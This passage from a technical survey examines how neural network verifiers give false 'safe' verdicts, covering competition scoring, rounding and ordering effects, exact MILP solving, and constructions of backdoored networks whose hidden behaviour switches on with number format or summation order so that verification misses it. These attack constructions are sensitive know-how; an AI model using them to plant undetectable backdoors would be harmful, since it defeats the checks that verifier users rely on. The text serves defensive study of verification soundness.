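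They then ran four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per query. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave false safe verdicts on two convolutional networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small patch of values with its mean. Both tools certified the one query with a hidden counterexample on the first network. The second network has nine such queries. α,β-CROWN certified all nine when it split neurons into cases and six when it split the input region, while NeuralSAT certified nine and three, respectively. The 2023 version of Marabou, an SMT-based verifier, falsely certified all ten queries on a convolutional network with the smooth activation function tanh, and 19 of 20 on two transformers. The 2024 version made no such error on the tanh network and does not support the transformers. PyRAT gave no false safe verdict on the networks it could process.

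Zhou and colleagues consider a programming error the likely cause of the average-pooling failures. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT compute their bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA, so they would share any mistake in it. The size of the error also suggests a programming mistake. The random search on trained networks overcame starting margins of up to $3.2\cdot10^{-4}$, whereas here the wrong class leads by around 0.01 in much smaller networks. Rounding would have to be far worse than in that search to hide such a lead. The verdicts are therefore very probably false for both the real-number network and the deployed one.

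The benchmark detects rounding failures poorly for the same reason. A verifier whose bounds are wrong by $10^{-6}$ would still detect a lead of 0.01. The lack of errors on many networks is also limited evidence that the tools are sound, since a verifier that times out makes no claim that could be wrong. On some of the larger regions, no tool could certify even the queries without a planted counterexample.

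The α,β-CROWN team later proposed a version for the annual competition. According to Kaulen and colleagues, every query in the 2025 edition has a counterexample, so any "safe" answer probably indicates a bug. Publishing this fact removes the safeguard that the mixed queries provided, because a developer could make a tool answer "unknown" on this benchmark. The 2026 competition included a version with two networks and 60 queries.

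Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, use no training and instead construct queries whose correct answers follow from a mathematical proof. They tested five verifiers and found several problems with numerical tolerances, as well as an implementation bug, in popular tools. Provably robust queries can reveal false alarms, so they complement planted counterexamples, which can reveal only false safe verdicts.

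### Conflicting verdicts in the annual competition

The verification competition, VNN-COMP, runs far more queries than any of these studies, but nobody knows the right answer to most of them. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 3,618 queries on 553 networks, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample, which proves that the tools that answered "safe" are wrong. A correct answer earns 10 points, an answer shown to be wrong loses 150, and "unknown" carries no penalty.

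The organisers therefore need a rule for when a counterexample is valid. Earlier editions accepted small violations of the constraints, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Suppose a property holds for all inputs up to 0.5 and fails just above it. One tool proves the property for inputs up to 0.5, and another returns 0.5000001 as a counterexample. With a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ on the input, the organisers would have had to accept both.

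In 2026 the organisers allowed no tolerance on the input. They ran each submitted input through a fixed version of the ONNX runtime on a CPU and compared the outputs with the property:

- If the outputs violate the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that answered "safe" is wrong.
- If the outputs miss a violation by at most $10^{-4}$, the tool that submitted the input gets full points, but the organisers don't penalise tools that answered "safe".
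- Otherwise the counterexample is incorrect.

This rule settles borderline cases by what one deployed version of the network outputs, the version that the ONNX runtime computes. If the runtime's rounding turns a tiny positive margin negative, a verifier can lose 150 points for answering "safe" even though the property holds for the real-number network. If rounding hides a tiny negative margin, a verifier that answered "safe" keeps its points even though the property is false for the real-number network.

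Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run itself uses finite precision, and that the rule makes results reproducible without defining validity for every implementation. The tolerance of $10^{-4}$ is also absolute, so its effect depends on the scale of the scores. Many of the wrong verdicts that Jia and Rinard found could escape a penalty under this rule, because an input that only the Winograd convolution on a graphics card misclassifies may well get the right class from the reference runtime, by a margin below $10^{-4}$.

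Most of the documented errors in the competition have causes other than rounding. In 2023, Marabou reported every query of a benchmark with two vision transformers as verified. The organisers later found these results unsound, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this to issues in Marabou's use of an external solver. That could mean numerical errors in the solver or a mistake in how Marabou called it. No participant had a counterexample for any of the queries, so some or all of the verdicts may be true even though Marabou had not proved them.

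In 2026 Agate's developer reported that a late bug in the new tool's code for writing out counterexamples had made them invalid, which leads to unsupported claims of a violation, not false guarantees. SobolBox, which finished twelfth, samples the network, searches for its extreme outputs, and answers "safe" if the extremes it found satisfy the property. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", since the search can miss the true extreme. NNV, which finished fifth, uses a statistical method on some larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The scoring does not distinguish such answers from proofs, so a "safe" answer earns 10 points either way if no tool produces a counterexample.

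### Queries without a known answer

The competition's chance of exposing a false safe verdict depends on the choice of queries. For the transformer benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team removed the images for which an attack with 1,000 random starts found an adversarial example. They warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. For a benchmark on CIFAR-100, a set of colour photographs in 100 classes, they deliberately kept a share of about 18% with known adversarial examples, so that the benchmark might expose an unsound tool. But because an attack found those examples, they do not test verifiers on counterexamples that attacks miss.

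Agreement between tools is weak evidence when the tools share components. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which both build on auto_LiRPA, agreed on false answers for the average-pooling network with nine planted counterexamples. Without those counterexamples, the second tool would have seemed to confirm the first. In 2026, the baseline tool SuperSimple also built on auto_LiRPA, and six of the 13 tools listed Gurobi as a required or optional solver. Separate solvers can also fail together, as they did on the omega network.

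ACT, another tool in the 2026 competition, checks its limits without a known answer or a second verifier. It runs sample inputs through the network and compares the network's internal values with the limits it has computed. A value outside its limits proves that the limits are wrong, whatever the answer to the query. On the digit classifier with the trigger pixel, this check would quickly expose an incorrect upper limit of 0 for the critical neuron, because about half of all random inputs within the radius brighten the pixel enough to make that neuron output 1. The sampled runs would have to add the bias last, as the deployed network does. But if the limits are correct and the solver loses the counterexample later, as the outward rounding in MIPVerify suggests, the check would not detect the error.

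## False guarantees from verifiers that are right about real arithmetic

Careful rounding inside a verifier would prevent many of the false verdicts described so far. In the paper that retested the omega network, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, Szász and colleagues argue that this is not enough. In their terms, a verifier is theoretically sound if its guarantees hold for the real-number network, and practically sound if they hold for the deployed network. Their main claim is that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness, and they support it with proofs and with networks on which every verifier they tested gives a wrong verdict.

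### The deployed verification problem

For the real-number network, robustness means that the margin $m(x')$ is positive for every $x'$ in the region. The deployed network's margin also depends on the environment $e$, which is everything apart from the weights and the input that can change the result. The environment includes the number format, the order of additions in each neuron, and smaller details. For example, Murray did not run his networks through TensorFlow because its binary32 code replaces subnormal numbers, the smallest nonzero numbers the format can hold, with zero.

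Let $E$ be the set of environments in which the network may run, and $\hat m_e(x')$ the margin that the program computes in environment $e$. The deployed verification problem is to decide whether

$$\min_{x'}\ \min_{e\in E}\ \hat m_e(x')>0,$$

where $x'$ ranges over the floating-point vectors in the region. If one program always adds in the same order on one machine, $E$ has a single member, and the problem matches the earlier definition of soundness for the deployed network. If the order can change from run to run, $E$ contains every order that a run might use. A "safe" verdict then has to hold for all of them, because nobody can tell in advance which one the next run will pick.

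The order of operations varies in practice. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a protocol for checking outsourced neural network computations, attributes the variation to parallel sums that group terms differently, to the merging of several operations into one, and to scheduling. The hardware matters too. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026), Möller, Imgrund and colleagues computed the same sum of squares on two Nvidia graphics cards. The exact value is 1 if the inputs are exact. The A100 returned 0.99999994 and the H100 returned 0.99999905, because the software selects a different matrix multiplication routine for each card.

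### When interval arithmetic encloses the program's result

Interval arithmetic with directed rounding is the standard way to make a verifier theoretically sound. It rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the exact value always lies between them. According to Proposition 6.1 by Szász and colleagues, the limits also enclose the program's result if the verifier performs the additions in the same order as the program.

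To see why, suppose the program has computed two numbers $a$ and $b$, and the verifier has lower limits $l_a\le a$ and $l_b\le b$. The exact sum $a+b$ is at least $l_a+l_b$. The program rounds $a+b$ to the nearest representable number, while the verifier rounds $l_a+l_b$ down. Rounding to nearest never reverses the order of two numbers, so the program's result cannot fall below the verifier's new lower limit. The same argument works for upper limits and for multiplication, and a ReLU does not round. The limits therefore stay valid through the whole network.

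The argument can also fail if the verifier uses a more precise number format than the program. A verifier that adds $2^{24}$ and 1 in binary64 gets an interval that contains only the exact sum, 16,777,217, but a binary32 program gets 16,777,216, which lies outside the interval. If the weights and inputs are binary32 numbers, binary32 intervals do enclose the result of a binary64 program that adds in the same order, because every binary32 number is also a binary64 number.

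Proposition 6.2 covers the case where the orders differ. The verifier's limits can then exclude the program's result, even though they correctly enclose the exact one. Three numbers are enough to show this. In a set of slides, Szász (2025) lists what happens to a sum with the exact value $2^{53}+2$ in three different orders. The values match those of $2^{53}$, 1 and 1 in binary64:

| Order of additions | Computed result | Interval with directed rounding |
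|---|---|---|
| $2^{53}+1+1$ | $2^{53}$ | $[2^{53},\ 2^{53}+4]$ |
| $1+2^{53}+1$ | $2^{53}$ | $[2^{53},\ 2^{53}+4]$ |
| $1+1+2^{53}$ | $2^{53}+2$ | $[2^{53}+2,\ 2^{53}+2]$ |

All three intervals contain the exact value, so a verifier is theoretically sound whichever one it uses. But a verifier that adds the two ones first gets an interval containing a single number, and a program that starts the sum with $2^{53}$ computes a number outside that interval.

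This difference can make a classifier predict the wrong class. Suppose a network subtracts $2^{53}$ from the sum and picks class A if the result exceeds 1, and class B otherwise. The verifier that adds the ones first computes exactly 2 and proves that the network always picks A, which is true in real arithmetic. But the program that starts with $2^{53}$ computes 0 and always picks B.

A verifier can easily break the matching order by accident. A common formula for intervals multiplies the positive weights by one set of input limits and the negative weights by the other, then adds the two partial sums, but the program doesn't separate the weights this way. Take a neuron with the weights $2^{54}$, $-1$ and $-1$ whose inputs are all 1. The interval formula gets $2^{54}$ for the positive part and $-2$ for the negative part, and adds them to get $2^{54}-2$, which is exactly representable. A program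 that adds from left to right first computes $2^{54}-1$, which lies halfway between two representable numbers and rounds back to $2^{54}$. It then loses the other 1 in the same way and returns $2^{54}$, which is outside the verifier's interval. This can happen even when both calculations use the same library, machine and number format.

### Why sorting does not help

When the program's order of addition is unknown, a verifier can't guarantee safe limits simply by adding the numbers in a sorted order. Proposition 6.3 shows that the resulting limits can still exclude what a program computes in another order. Adding the large number first, as in the table's top row, gives an interval wide enough to contain all three computed results, but this rule doesn't work in general.

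Short sums refute each of the obvious rules:

| Sorting rule for the verifier | Sum in that order | Verifier's interval | A different order | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest value first | $1+1+2^{53}$ | only $2^{53}+2$ | $2^{53}+1+1$ | $2^{53}$ |
| Largest value first | $-1-1-2^{53}$ | only $-2^{53}-2$ | $-2^{53}-1-1$ | $-2^{53}$ |
| Smallest magnitude first | $1+1+2^{53}$ | only $2^{53}+2$ | $2^{53}+1+1$ | $2^{53}$ |
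| Largest magnitude first | $2^{54}-2^{54}+1$ | only 1 | $2^{54}+1-2^{54}$ | 0 |

In each row, adding the terms in sorted order happens to need no rounding, so directed rounding does not widen the bounds. The last row is the sum inside the omega network. Adding the terms from largest to smallest magnitude causes a rounding error in $2^{53}+1+1$ but not here, because the two large numbers cancel before the 1 is added.

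The verifier could instead try every order and keep the lowest and highest results. Three numbers can be added in three ways, since swapping the two numbers in a single addition doesn't change the result. Ten numbers can be added in 34,459,425 ways, and a neuron in a small image classifier can have several hundred inputs. Szász and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard. If so, no algorithm can do it efficiently for all sums unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Szász and colleagues also argue more generally that practical soundness is much harder to compute than theoretical soundness.

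Even if the conjecture is true, it only rules out an efficient method for finding the exact extremes. A looser bound that holds for every order takes little compute. Murray uses a classical one, in which the error of a sum of $n$ products is at most roughly $n\cdot2^{-53}$ in binary64 (or $n\cdot2^{-24}$ in binary32) times the sum of the products' absolute values. Extremely small products need a tiny extra term. The bound may be far wider than anything the program would produce, and a verifier with wide bounds leaves more queries undecided.

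### Networks that react to precision or order

The short sums show that a theoretically sound verifier can be wrong about a neuron. Szász and colleagues then built whole networks that behave normally in one environment and misbehave in another. These networks contain a neuron whose output depends on the environment and not on the image.

A neuron's output can depend on the number format when one format loses digits that another keeps. Computed from left to right, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ is 0 in binary32 and 1 in binary64. The exact value is 1, so an analysis of the real-number network does not cover the case where the result is 0. A neuron's output can also depend on the order of addition if it computes a sum like the one in the omega network, which gives 1 or 0 depending on the order. The rest of the network can use either neuron's output as a switch for hidden behaviour.

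The trigger in the 2021 digit classifier was a pixel in the input, so a verifier that handled the sum correctly would find it. Here, if the switch is off in exact arithmetic, the real-number network has no bad behaviour to find, and a certificate of robustness can be true of it. Testing any number of images on a machine that leaves the switch off would not reveal the hidden behaviour either.

Szász and colleagues ran their networks in PyTorch and in Flux, a machine-learning library for the Julia language, on CPUs and on graphics cards. In environments where the hidden behaviour stayed off, the network classified 98.11% of the MNIST test images correctly. Where it turned on, the network classified only 0.11% correctly, or 11 images out of 10,000. Random guessing would get about 10% right, so the network was reliably wrong. In such an environment, almost every certificate fails at the original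 test image, without any perturbation.

All ten verifier configurations tested, including MIPVerify, β-CROWN and DeepPoly, failed on both the precision-sensitive network and the hardest of the order-sensitive networks.

The result is unsurprising for most of these tools, because they are designed to verify the real-number network and have no reason to account for running it in another format. It is more surprising for DeepPoly and DeepZ, which add an error term to each sum and passed the retest of the omega network for that reason. Murray even lists both among the verifiers that are sound for the network's floating-point execution.

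The two papers are easier to reconcile on precision than they look. An error term sized for binary64 does not bound the rounding errors of a binary32 program, which are about half a billion times larger. Murray's comparison uses a GPU version of DeepPoly with separate modes for binary64 and binary32 networks. Such a tool can be sound for the format its user selects and still fail if the network runs in a different one.

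The failures that depend on the order of addition may come from an error term that is too small. In binary64 the term is $2^{-52}$ times the size of each number, which covers two roundings of the full sum, but a sum of many numbers has many roundings. For example, a program that adds ten ones to $2^{53}$, one at a time, returns $2^{53}$ because each one is lost to rounding. The exact sum is $2^{53}+10$, and the error term is only a little over 2. A verifier that adds the ones first and then applies this term gets a lower limit well above $2^{53}$, so it excludes the program's result. Szász and colleagues' hardest order may not work in exactly this way, but a fixed term per number cannot cover every order of a long sum.

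### A certifier that makes no rounding errors

Nearly all the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested computed in floating point themselves, which makes it harder to say how much of a failure comes from the gap between the real-arithmetic network and its floating-point implementation. Murray isolated that gap by testing a certifier that computes in exact fractions and whose developers formally verified that its check is correct for real arithmetic. He found no false certificates at ordinary radii on naturally trained networks, then let an attacker choose the weights.

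The attacker adds a large constant to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancels it in the output layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the certifier's sensitivity limits do not depend on added constants. In binary32, the inflated values produce large rounding errors in the output layer. Cancelling the constants removes the inflation but not these errors. Murray reports that the gap between the real-number network and the deployed one grew by about six orders of magnitude.

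The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the radius that the deployed network puts in a different class. The same construction produced 204 refuted certificates on Fashion MNIST (2.5% of those issued) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%). These counts are minimums, because his search can miss counterexamples. Both images in every pair have ordinary 8-bit pixel values, so restricting inputs to real image files would not have excluded them.

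The certifier starts from the scores that the binary32 program computes for the test image, so this is not purely a case of a correct verdict about the wrong network. Rounding can inflate the margin at the test image as well as reduce it at the other image, and exact arithmetic inside the certifier cannot correct either error.

At most 7.9% of the certificates turned out to be false, whereas the environment-sensitive networks by Szász and colleagues misclassify almost everything once the switch is on. But Murray's attacker needs to know much less about the program. The large constants increase the rounding errors of any ordinary binary32 program, so the attacker can choose the weights without predicting a particular order of additions. Only the search for a matching image depends on the details of the program.

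### How realistic is such a supplier?

Szász and colleagues assume that the attacker supplies the weights and knows something about the machines on which the network will be verified and used. Like the omega network, their attack threatens only people who verify a network that somebody else supplied, such as the certification authority that Zombori and colleagues expected.

An ordinary backdoor triggered by a mark on the image is easier to build, but a correct verifier would find it if the mark lies within the permitted region. A switch that depends on the environment is attractive to an attacker because it leaves no triggering input for the verifier to find.

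How much the supplier has to know depends on the switch. For a switch that depends on precision, the supplier only has to guess that the verifier will analyse the exact or binary64 network and the customer will run it in binary32. That guess will often be right, since binary32 is the default in the common libraries. For a switch that depends on the order of additions, the supplier has to know that order, which is rarely documented. *TAO* mentions tools such as FPRev that recover it by running experiments on a given combination of software and hardware, so a supplier with access to the same graphics card and library version as the customer could measure it.

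Möller and colleagues offer the best evidence that an attacker can exploit small differences between machines. Their attacker is a supplier, or someone who tampers with a published model, and knows that the victim develops on one type of graphics card and runs the finished system on another. They altered standard image classifiers so that one chosen image gets different classes on the two cards. They tested five Nvidia configurations, making 100 attempts for each pair. In binary32, the attack succeeded more than 94% of the time for every pair except an A100 and a virtual partition of the same type of card, which produced identical results on one of the three architectures. The altered networks kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

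This attack needs neither enormous weights nor a special sum, so it is harder to notice than the networks by Szász and colleagues. It is also much narrower. Its success rate dropped as Möller and colleagues added target images, and it became ineffective with more than four.

The method would also not usually produce a false guarantee of robustness. It moves the decision boundary very close to the chosen image, so the real-number network itself has a counterexample nearby, and a correct complete verifier would find it at any ordinary radius. Möller and colleagues' results support the assumption that a supplier can know and use the victim's hardware, but they give little evidence of how often a verifier would miss the attack, because the study did not test verifiers.

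The main weakness of the environment-sensitive networks is that they can be detected. Szász and colleagues concede that the very large weights are easy to spot on inspection. The random weight changes that expose the omega network could also work here. A binary32 switch relies on numbers that are smaller than their neighbours by a factor of about $2^{24}$, or 17 million. Changing every weight by around one part in a million, which the honest digit classifier tolerated, should introduce differences larger than those small numbers. The switch would then take the same position in both formats, so the hidden behaviour would either disappear or show up in ordinary testing.

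### An order that no tested program used

A more basic problem with the hardest order is that it occurred in none of the environments that Szász and colleagues tried. The network built around it therefore kept its normal accuracy in PyTorch and Flux, on both CPUs and GPUs. The ten verifiers that certified this network were wrong only for an environment that nobody had observed.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on $E$. The certificate is false if $E$ contains every possible order of addition. But if a user will only run the network in one of the tested environments, the hidden behaviour never appears, and the test gives that user no reason to reject the certificate. Szász and colleagues have a good reason to consider every order, because parallel programs guarantee little about the order in which they add, and the next version of a library may add differently. However, a graphics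 card splits a sum into blocks and combines them in a limited number of ways, so most of the 34 million ways to add ten numbers will never occur on it. A bound that holds for all of them covers many programs that do not exist and leaves more queries undecided.

The precision test does not have this weakness. Binary32 and binary64 are both in everyday use, and few people would think of the routine conversion from one to the other as changing the network. The test is therefore stronger evidence against the verifiers, although the problem it exposes is easier to fix, since a tool can take the format as an input and bound its rounding errors.

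Szász's slides conclude that no existing neural network verifier is sound for floating point. Ten configurations cannot establish such a general claim, and the published abstract limits it to the state-of-the-art verifiers known to its authors. Murray names several tools, some older than the 2025 paper, that analyse the network's floating-point execution, though mostly on small networks. Manino and colleagues go further and verify the source code that performs the calculation.

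Murray later accepted the central point but narrowed it. He found a bound that holds for any order of summation in ordinary binary32 arithmetic, so there is no need to find the worst order. Checking against this bound rejects all the false certificates from his altered networks. The bound still assumes that each operation rounds in the standard way. He leaves operations that fuse several steps, routines written for particular hardware, and low-precision accelerators to future work, and says that a mismatch with the assumed arithmetic "undermines any verifier".

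## Sound bounds and exact arithmetic inside the solver

MIPVerify's false verdict on the omega network came from rounding in the verifier, not in the network. A method that Neumaier and Shcherbina published in 2004, thirteen years before MIPVerify, can prevent such errors. It keeps the fast floating-point solver and corrects its answer afterwards.

### A lower bound that holds for any weights

Suppose the solver minimises $c\cdot x$ subject to $Ax\ge b$, where every variable has known limits $l_j\le x_j\le u_j$. In a robustness query, $c\cdot x$ is the margin up to a constant, and a positive lower bound on the margin is enough to discard a branch.

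Choose a weight $\lambda_i\ge0$ for each constraint. Every permitted $x$ satisfies $\lambda\cdot Ax\ge\lambda\cdot b$, so

$$c\cdot x=\lambda\cdot Ax+(c-A^{\top}\lambda)\cdot x\;\ge\;\lambda\cdot b+r\cdot x,\qquad r=c-A^{\top}\lambda.$$

The leftover $r\cdot x$ is smallest when each variable with a positive $r_j$ sits at its lower limit and each variable with a negative $r_j$ sits at its upper limit. This gives the safe bound:

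$$c\cdot x\;\ge\;\lambda\cdot b+\sum_j\min(r_jl_j,\;r_ju_j).$$

The best weights give the exact minimum of the linear program, and any others give a lower but still valid bound. A verifier can therefore take the approximate dual values that the solver returns, replace any negative ones with zero, and use them as the weights.

The same formula can also be used to check a claim that a branch has no solution. If the objective is zero and the bound is positive, the constraints contradict each other. Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Numerically Safe Gomory Mixed-Integer Cuts*, credit Neumaier and Shcherbina with safe bounds, safe infeasibility certificates and safe cuts.

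For example, suppose a branch has margin $2x_1+3x_2-6.02$, with the constraint $x_1+2x_2\ge4$ and both variables between 0 and 10. The smallest margin is $-0.02$, at $x_1=0$, $x_2=2$, so the branch contains a counterexample. The best weight on the constraint is $\lambda=1.5$, which is also the largest allowed, because the dual problem requires $2\lambda\le3$. A solver with a tolerance can return a weight that is slightly too large.

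| Weight $\lambda$ | Uncorrected bound, $4\lambda-6.02$ | Leftover $r$ | Correction | Safe bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.02 | (0.5, 0) | 0 | −0.02 |
| 1.49 | −0.06 | (0.51, 0.02) | 0 | −0.06 |
| 1.51 | +0.02 | (0.49, −0.02) | −0.2 | −0.18 |

With $\lambda=1.51$, a solver that trusts the uncorrected value discards the branch and loses the counterexample. The correction multiplies the violation of 0.02 by the upper limit of 10 and subtracts the result, which keeps the branch open. (The error in this weight is far larger than a real solver would normally accept, but the mechanism is the same.)

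*Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming* (Steffy and Wolter, 2013) proves that the correction equals the violations times the corresponding variable limits. A violation of $10^{-6}$, Gurobi's default tolerance, weakens the bound by $10^{-5}$ if the variable is at most 10, but by 1 if the variable can reach a million. Loose limits therefore make the safe bound less tight, but it remains valid.

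### Computing the bound in floating point

Evaluating the formula's sums and products also introduces rounding error. Directed rounding accounts for this error without exact arithmetic. The program computes each $r_j$ twice, once rounding down and once rounding up, multiplies each result by both limits, and keeps the smallest product. It then adds everything up while rounding down.

For example, suppose $c_j=0.3$, the only coefficient in the column is 3, and the weight is 0.1. In binary64, the product of 3 and the stored 0.1 falls halfway between two neighbouring numbers. Rounding down gives the stored 0.3, so $r_j=0$, and rounding up gives 0.30000000000000004, so $r_j\approx-5.6\cdot10^{-17}$. The exact leftover is about $-2.8\cdot10^{-17}$, which is between the two. If $x_j$ is at most 10, the verifier subtracts about $5.6\cdot10^{-16}$.

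This takes little computation compared with solving the linear program. Keil, in *Verified Linear Programming*, writes that the number of operations needed to compute a bound by Jansson grows with the square of the problem size. Jansson's bound is the same as Neumaier and Shcherbina's when all limits are finite.

A safe bound protects against rounding but not against mistakes in the code or the formula. *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds*, by Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues, reports two sign errors in the 2004 paper's formulas for one form of the problem. More than thirty publications had cited the 2004 paper by the time they noticed the errors, which they did only because their own optimisation program, GlobSol, gave contradictory results. On a small portfolio problem with an exact minimum of −18,000, the printed formulas gave an invalid lower bound of −3,022.57,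 and the corrected version gave −18,962.81. The review recommends computing the bound with an interval arithmetic package, because the formula is then shorter and harder to get wrong.

Bound propagation already has the first half of this protection. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) shows that β-CROWN's bound comes from a dual problem of the same kind. The weights $\beta$ belong to the neurons that the search has split, and the remaining linear function is minimised over the input region by subtracting $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. In real arithmetic every non-negative $\beta$ gives a valid bound, so poor gradient steps only weaken it. Evaluating the bound in floating point still introduces rounding error. Directed rounding would account for that error, but PyTorch, on which β-CROWN runs, doesn't let a program choose the rounding direction (Tsao and Talbot, 2026, *Towards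 Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*).

### Why the limits and coefficients must be sound too

The safe bound needs each variable to have a finite limit in the direction $r_j$ pushes it, since otherwise the correction is infinite. Many optimisation problems lack such limits, including 31 of the 59 that Steffy and Wolter tested. They developed a second method, project-and-shift, for these problems. It repairs the weights so that they satisfy the dual constraints exactly, which requires solving one or two linear programs in exact arithmetic at the start of the search.

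A network query doesn't need this method because the binary variables lie between 0 and 1, the input region bounds every pixel, and interval arithmetic then gives finite bounds for every neuron.

Those limits have to be correct, however, because the safe bound is guaranteed only for the model the verifier wrote down. If a neuron can reach 0.4 but the model caps it at 0.25, the verifier gets a valid bound for the wrong problem. The limits also appear as coefficients in the ReLU constraints $y\le u\,a$ and $y\le z-l(1-a)$, where rounding them outward is enough. Raising $u$ loosens the first constraint and lowering $l$ loosens the second, and a looser constraint never excludes a genuine input. The verifier should round the edges of the input region outward for the same reason.

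The equations $z=w\cdot x+b$ are harder, because an equation has no safe side to round towards. A verifier can copy the network's binary32 weights into binary64 exactly. But if it merges two layers, or subtracts the weights of two class scores to form the margin, the new coefficients may round. It must then keep them as exact fractions or replace the equation with two inequalities,

$$w\cdot x+b-\delta\;\le\;z\;\le\;w\cdot x+b+\delta,$$

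where $\delta$ covers the error in each coefficient times the largest value of its variable.

MIPVerify also gets neuron limits from linear programs, and each of these programs needs its own safe bound. In an earlier example, the solver had to maximise $5\cdot10^{-7}\,t$ for $t$ up to a million, and its stopping rule allowed it to return 0. The safe bound treats the whole coefficient $5\cdot10^{-7}$ as leftover, multiplies it by the limit on $t$, and returns 0.5, the correct maximum.

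A commercial MILP solver runs the search internally and normally returns no weights for the branches it discards, so a verifier that receives only the status "infeasible" cannot correct the result for rounding error. The verifier has to either run the search itself, calling the solver for one linear program at a time, or use a solver that computes safe bounds internally.

### The omega network with safe bounds

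Directed rounding keeps the upper limit of the omega network's critical neuron from falling below its exact value of 1, although the computed limit can be as high as 4. MIPVerify appears to round its intervals this way, so the 1 was probably lost later, in the solver. The safe bound protects against rounding errors in that step. The branch where the neuron is active contains a real counterexample with a margin of −1. Because the bound is valid for every choice of weights, it cannot exceed −1, however badly the solver rounds. The verifier therefore cannot discard the branch or answer "safe".

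A verifier with safe bounds may still miss the counterexample, because absorption can make that point appear to violate a constraint by 1, and the solver then rejects it. Once the search has fixed every binary variable, it has nothing left to split, and the verifier must return "unknown". Rounding outward can also stop the verifier from proving true properties. If a property depends on the neuron's input staying below 1.5, a verifier that computes an upper bound of 4 cannot prove it. With safe bounds alone, a verifier is sound for the real-number network but no longer complete. To settle the remaining branches, it has to solve some linear programs exactly.

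### Exact rational solving

Every floating-point weight is an exact fraction, and the simplex method only adds, subtracts, multiplies, divides and compares numbers, so a program can run it on fractions without rounding. But the numerators and denominators can grow very long, and Eifler and Gleixner (2021) note in *A Computational Status Update for Exact Rational Mixed Integer Programming* that this purely symbolic approach quickly becomes too slow in general.

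Practical exact solvers first solve the linear program in floating point, because the solver usually ends at the right basis, or close to it, even when its numbers are slightly off. They then compute the solution for that basis in fractions and check it exactly. *A Hybrid Branch-and-Bound Approach for Exact Rational Mixed-Integer Programming* (2013), by Cook, Koch, Steffy and Wolter, describes a MILP solver built on this idea. In most branches, it uses a safe bound instead of solving the linear program exactly. Eifler and Gleixner rewrote the solver with exact presolve and a faster exact linear solver. Within two hours, their version solved 47 of the 240 problems in MIPLIB 2017, a standard benchmark, compared with 17 for the original.

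This work is now part of the open-source solver SCIP, as the exact mode described in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025). This mode reads all coefficients as fractions and presolves in rational arithmetic with zero tolerances. For each branch, it first tries a fast bounding method, either Neumaier and Shcherbina's (which SCIP's developers call bound shift) or project-and-shift. It solves the linear program exactly if these fail and in certain other cases, such as when the search has fixed all integer variables, which would happen with the omega network. The solver also tightens variable limits with directed rounding, a step that *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* (2024) added to the exact version.

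Hojny and colleagues compared the exact mode with SCIP's normal mode and with a reduced floating-point mode without the features that exact mode does not yet support. They used MIPLIB 2017 with three random seeds per problem and a two-hour time limit. The table covers the 350 runs that at least one setting finished, and its last column covers only the 153 that all three finished. The times are shifted geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very slow problems.

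| Setting | Solved, out of 350 | Mean time, 350 runs | Mean time, 153 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 161 | 2,731 s | 798 s |
| Floating point, reduced features | 235 | 1,059 s | 223 s |
| Floating point, default | 342 | 255 s | 118 s |

Exact solving took 10.8 times as long as the default mode on the 350 runs and 6.8 times as long on the 153. The first factor probably understates the difference, because the time limit cut off the 189 runs that exact mode did not finish. Compared with the reduced mode, exact solving took 2.6 and 3.6 times as long, respectively. Much of the gap therefore comes from missing features rather than exact arithmetic, and it may shrink as SCIP's developers add them. Exact mode searched about ten times as many branches as the default mode on the 350 runs.

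### Jia and Rinard's objections to exact solving

Jia and Rinard considered exact MILP solvers as a possible fix for complete verifiers when they published their attack. They wrote that nobody had applied exact or conservative solvers to neural networks, and they raised three objections.

Jia and Rinard noted that nobody had studied how efficiently an exact solver handles the large computations in a neural network, and they expected the answer to be unsatisfactory. The timings from SCIP only partly answer this objection, though they make exact solving look more practical than it did in 2020. At SCIP's slowdown factor of 10.8 on MIPLIB, MIPVerify's mean of 3.52 seconds per query on one digit classifier would become about 38 seconds. This is a guess, because MIPLIB contains general optimisation problems, which differ from network queries. All variables in a network query have finite limits,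 so the solver can always use the safe bound that is fastest to compute. But a fully connected layer links each neuron to every neuron in the layer before, so the exact solver has to factor dense matrices of fractions. Verifiers also tend to use Gurobi, which is usually faster than SCIP, so the real slowdown is probably larger.

**Exact construction of the model.** An exact solver doesn't help if the verifier gives it rounded coefficients or false neuron limits. Jia and Rinard observed that no existing verifier had tried to define exact arithmetic on the network's weights. This looks like the easiest objection to overcome. Outward rounding is enough for the limits, and exact SCIP accepts fractions as input, so the verifier only has to write the weights as fractions. The certifier that Murray tested already computes in exact fractions, although it uses no solver.

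A verdict from exact arithmetic applies only to an exact implementation of the network, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that offers one. An exact verifier would still certify the networks by Szász and colleagues that misbehave only in some environments. To account for the network's own rounding, a verifier needs a different model of the network, which a later section discusses.

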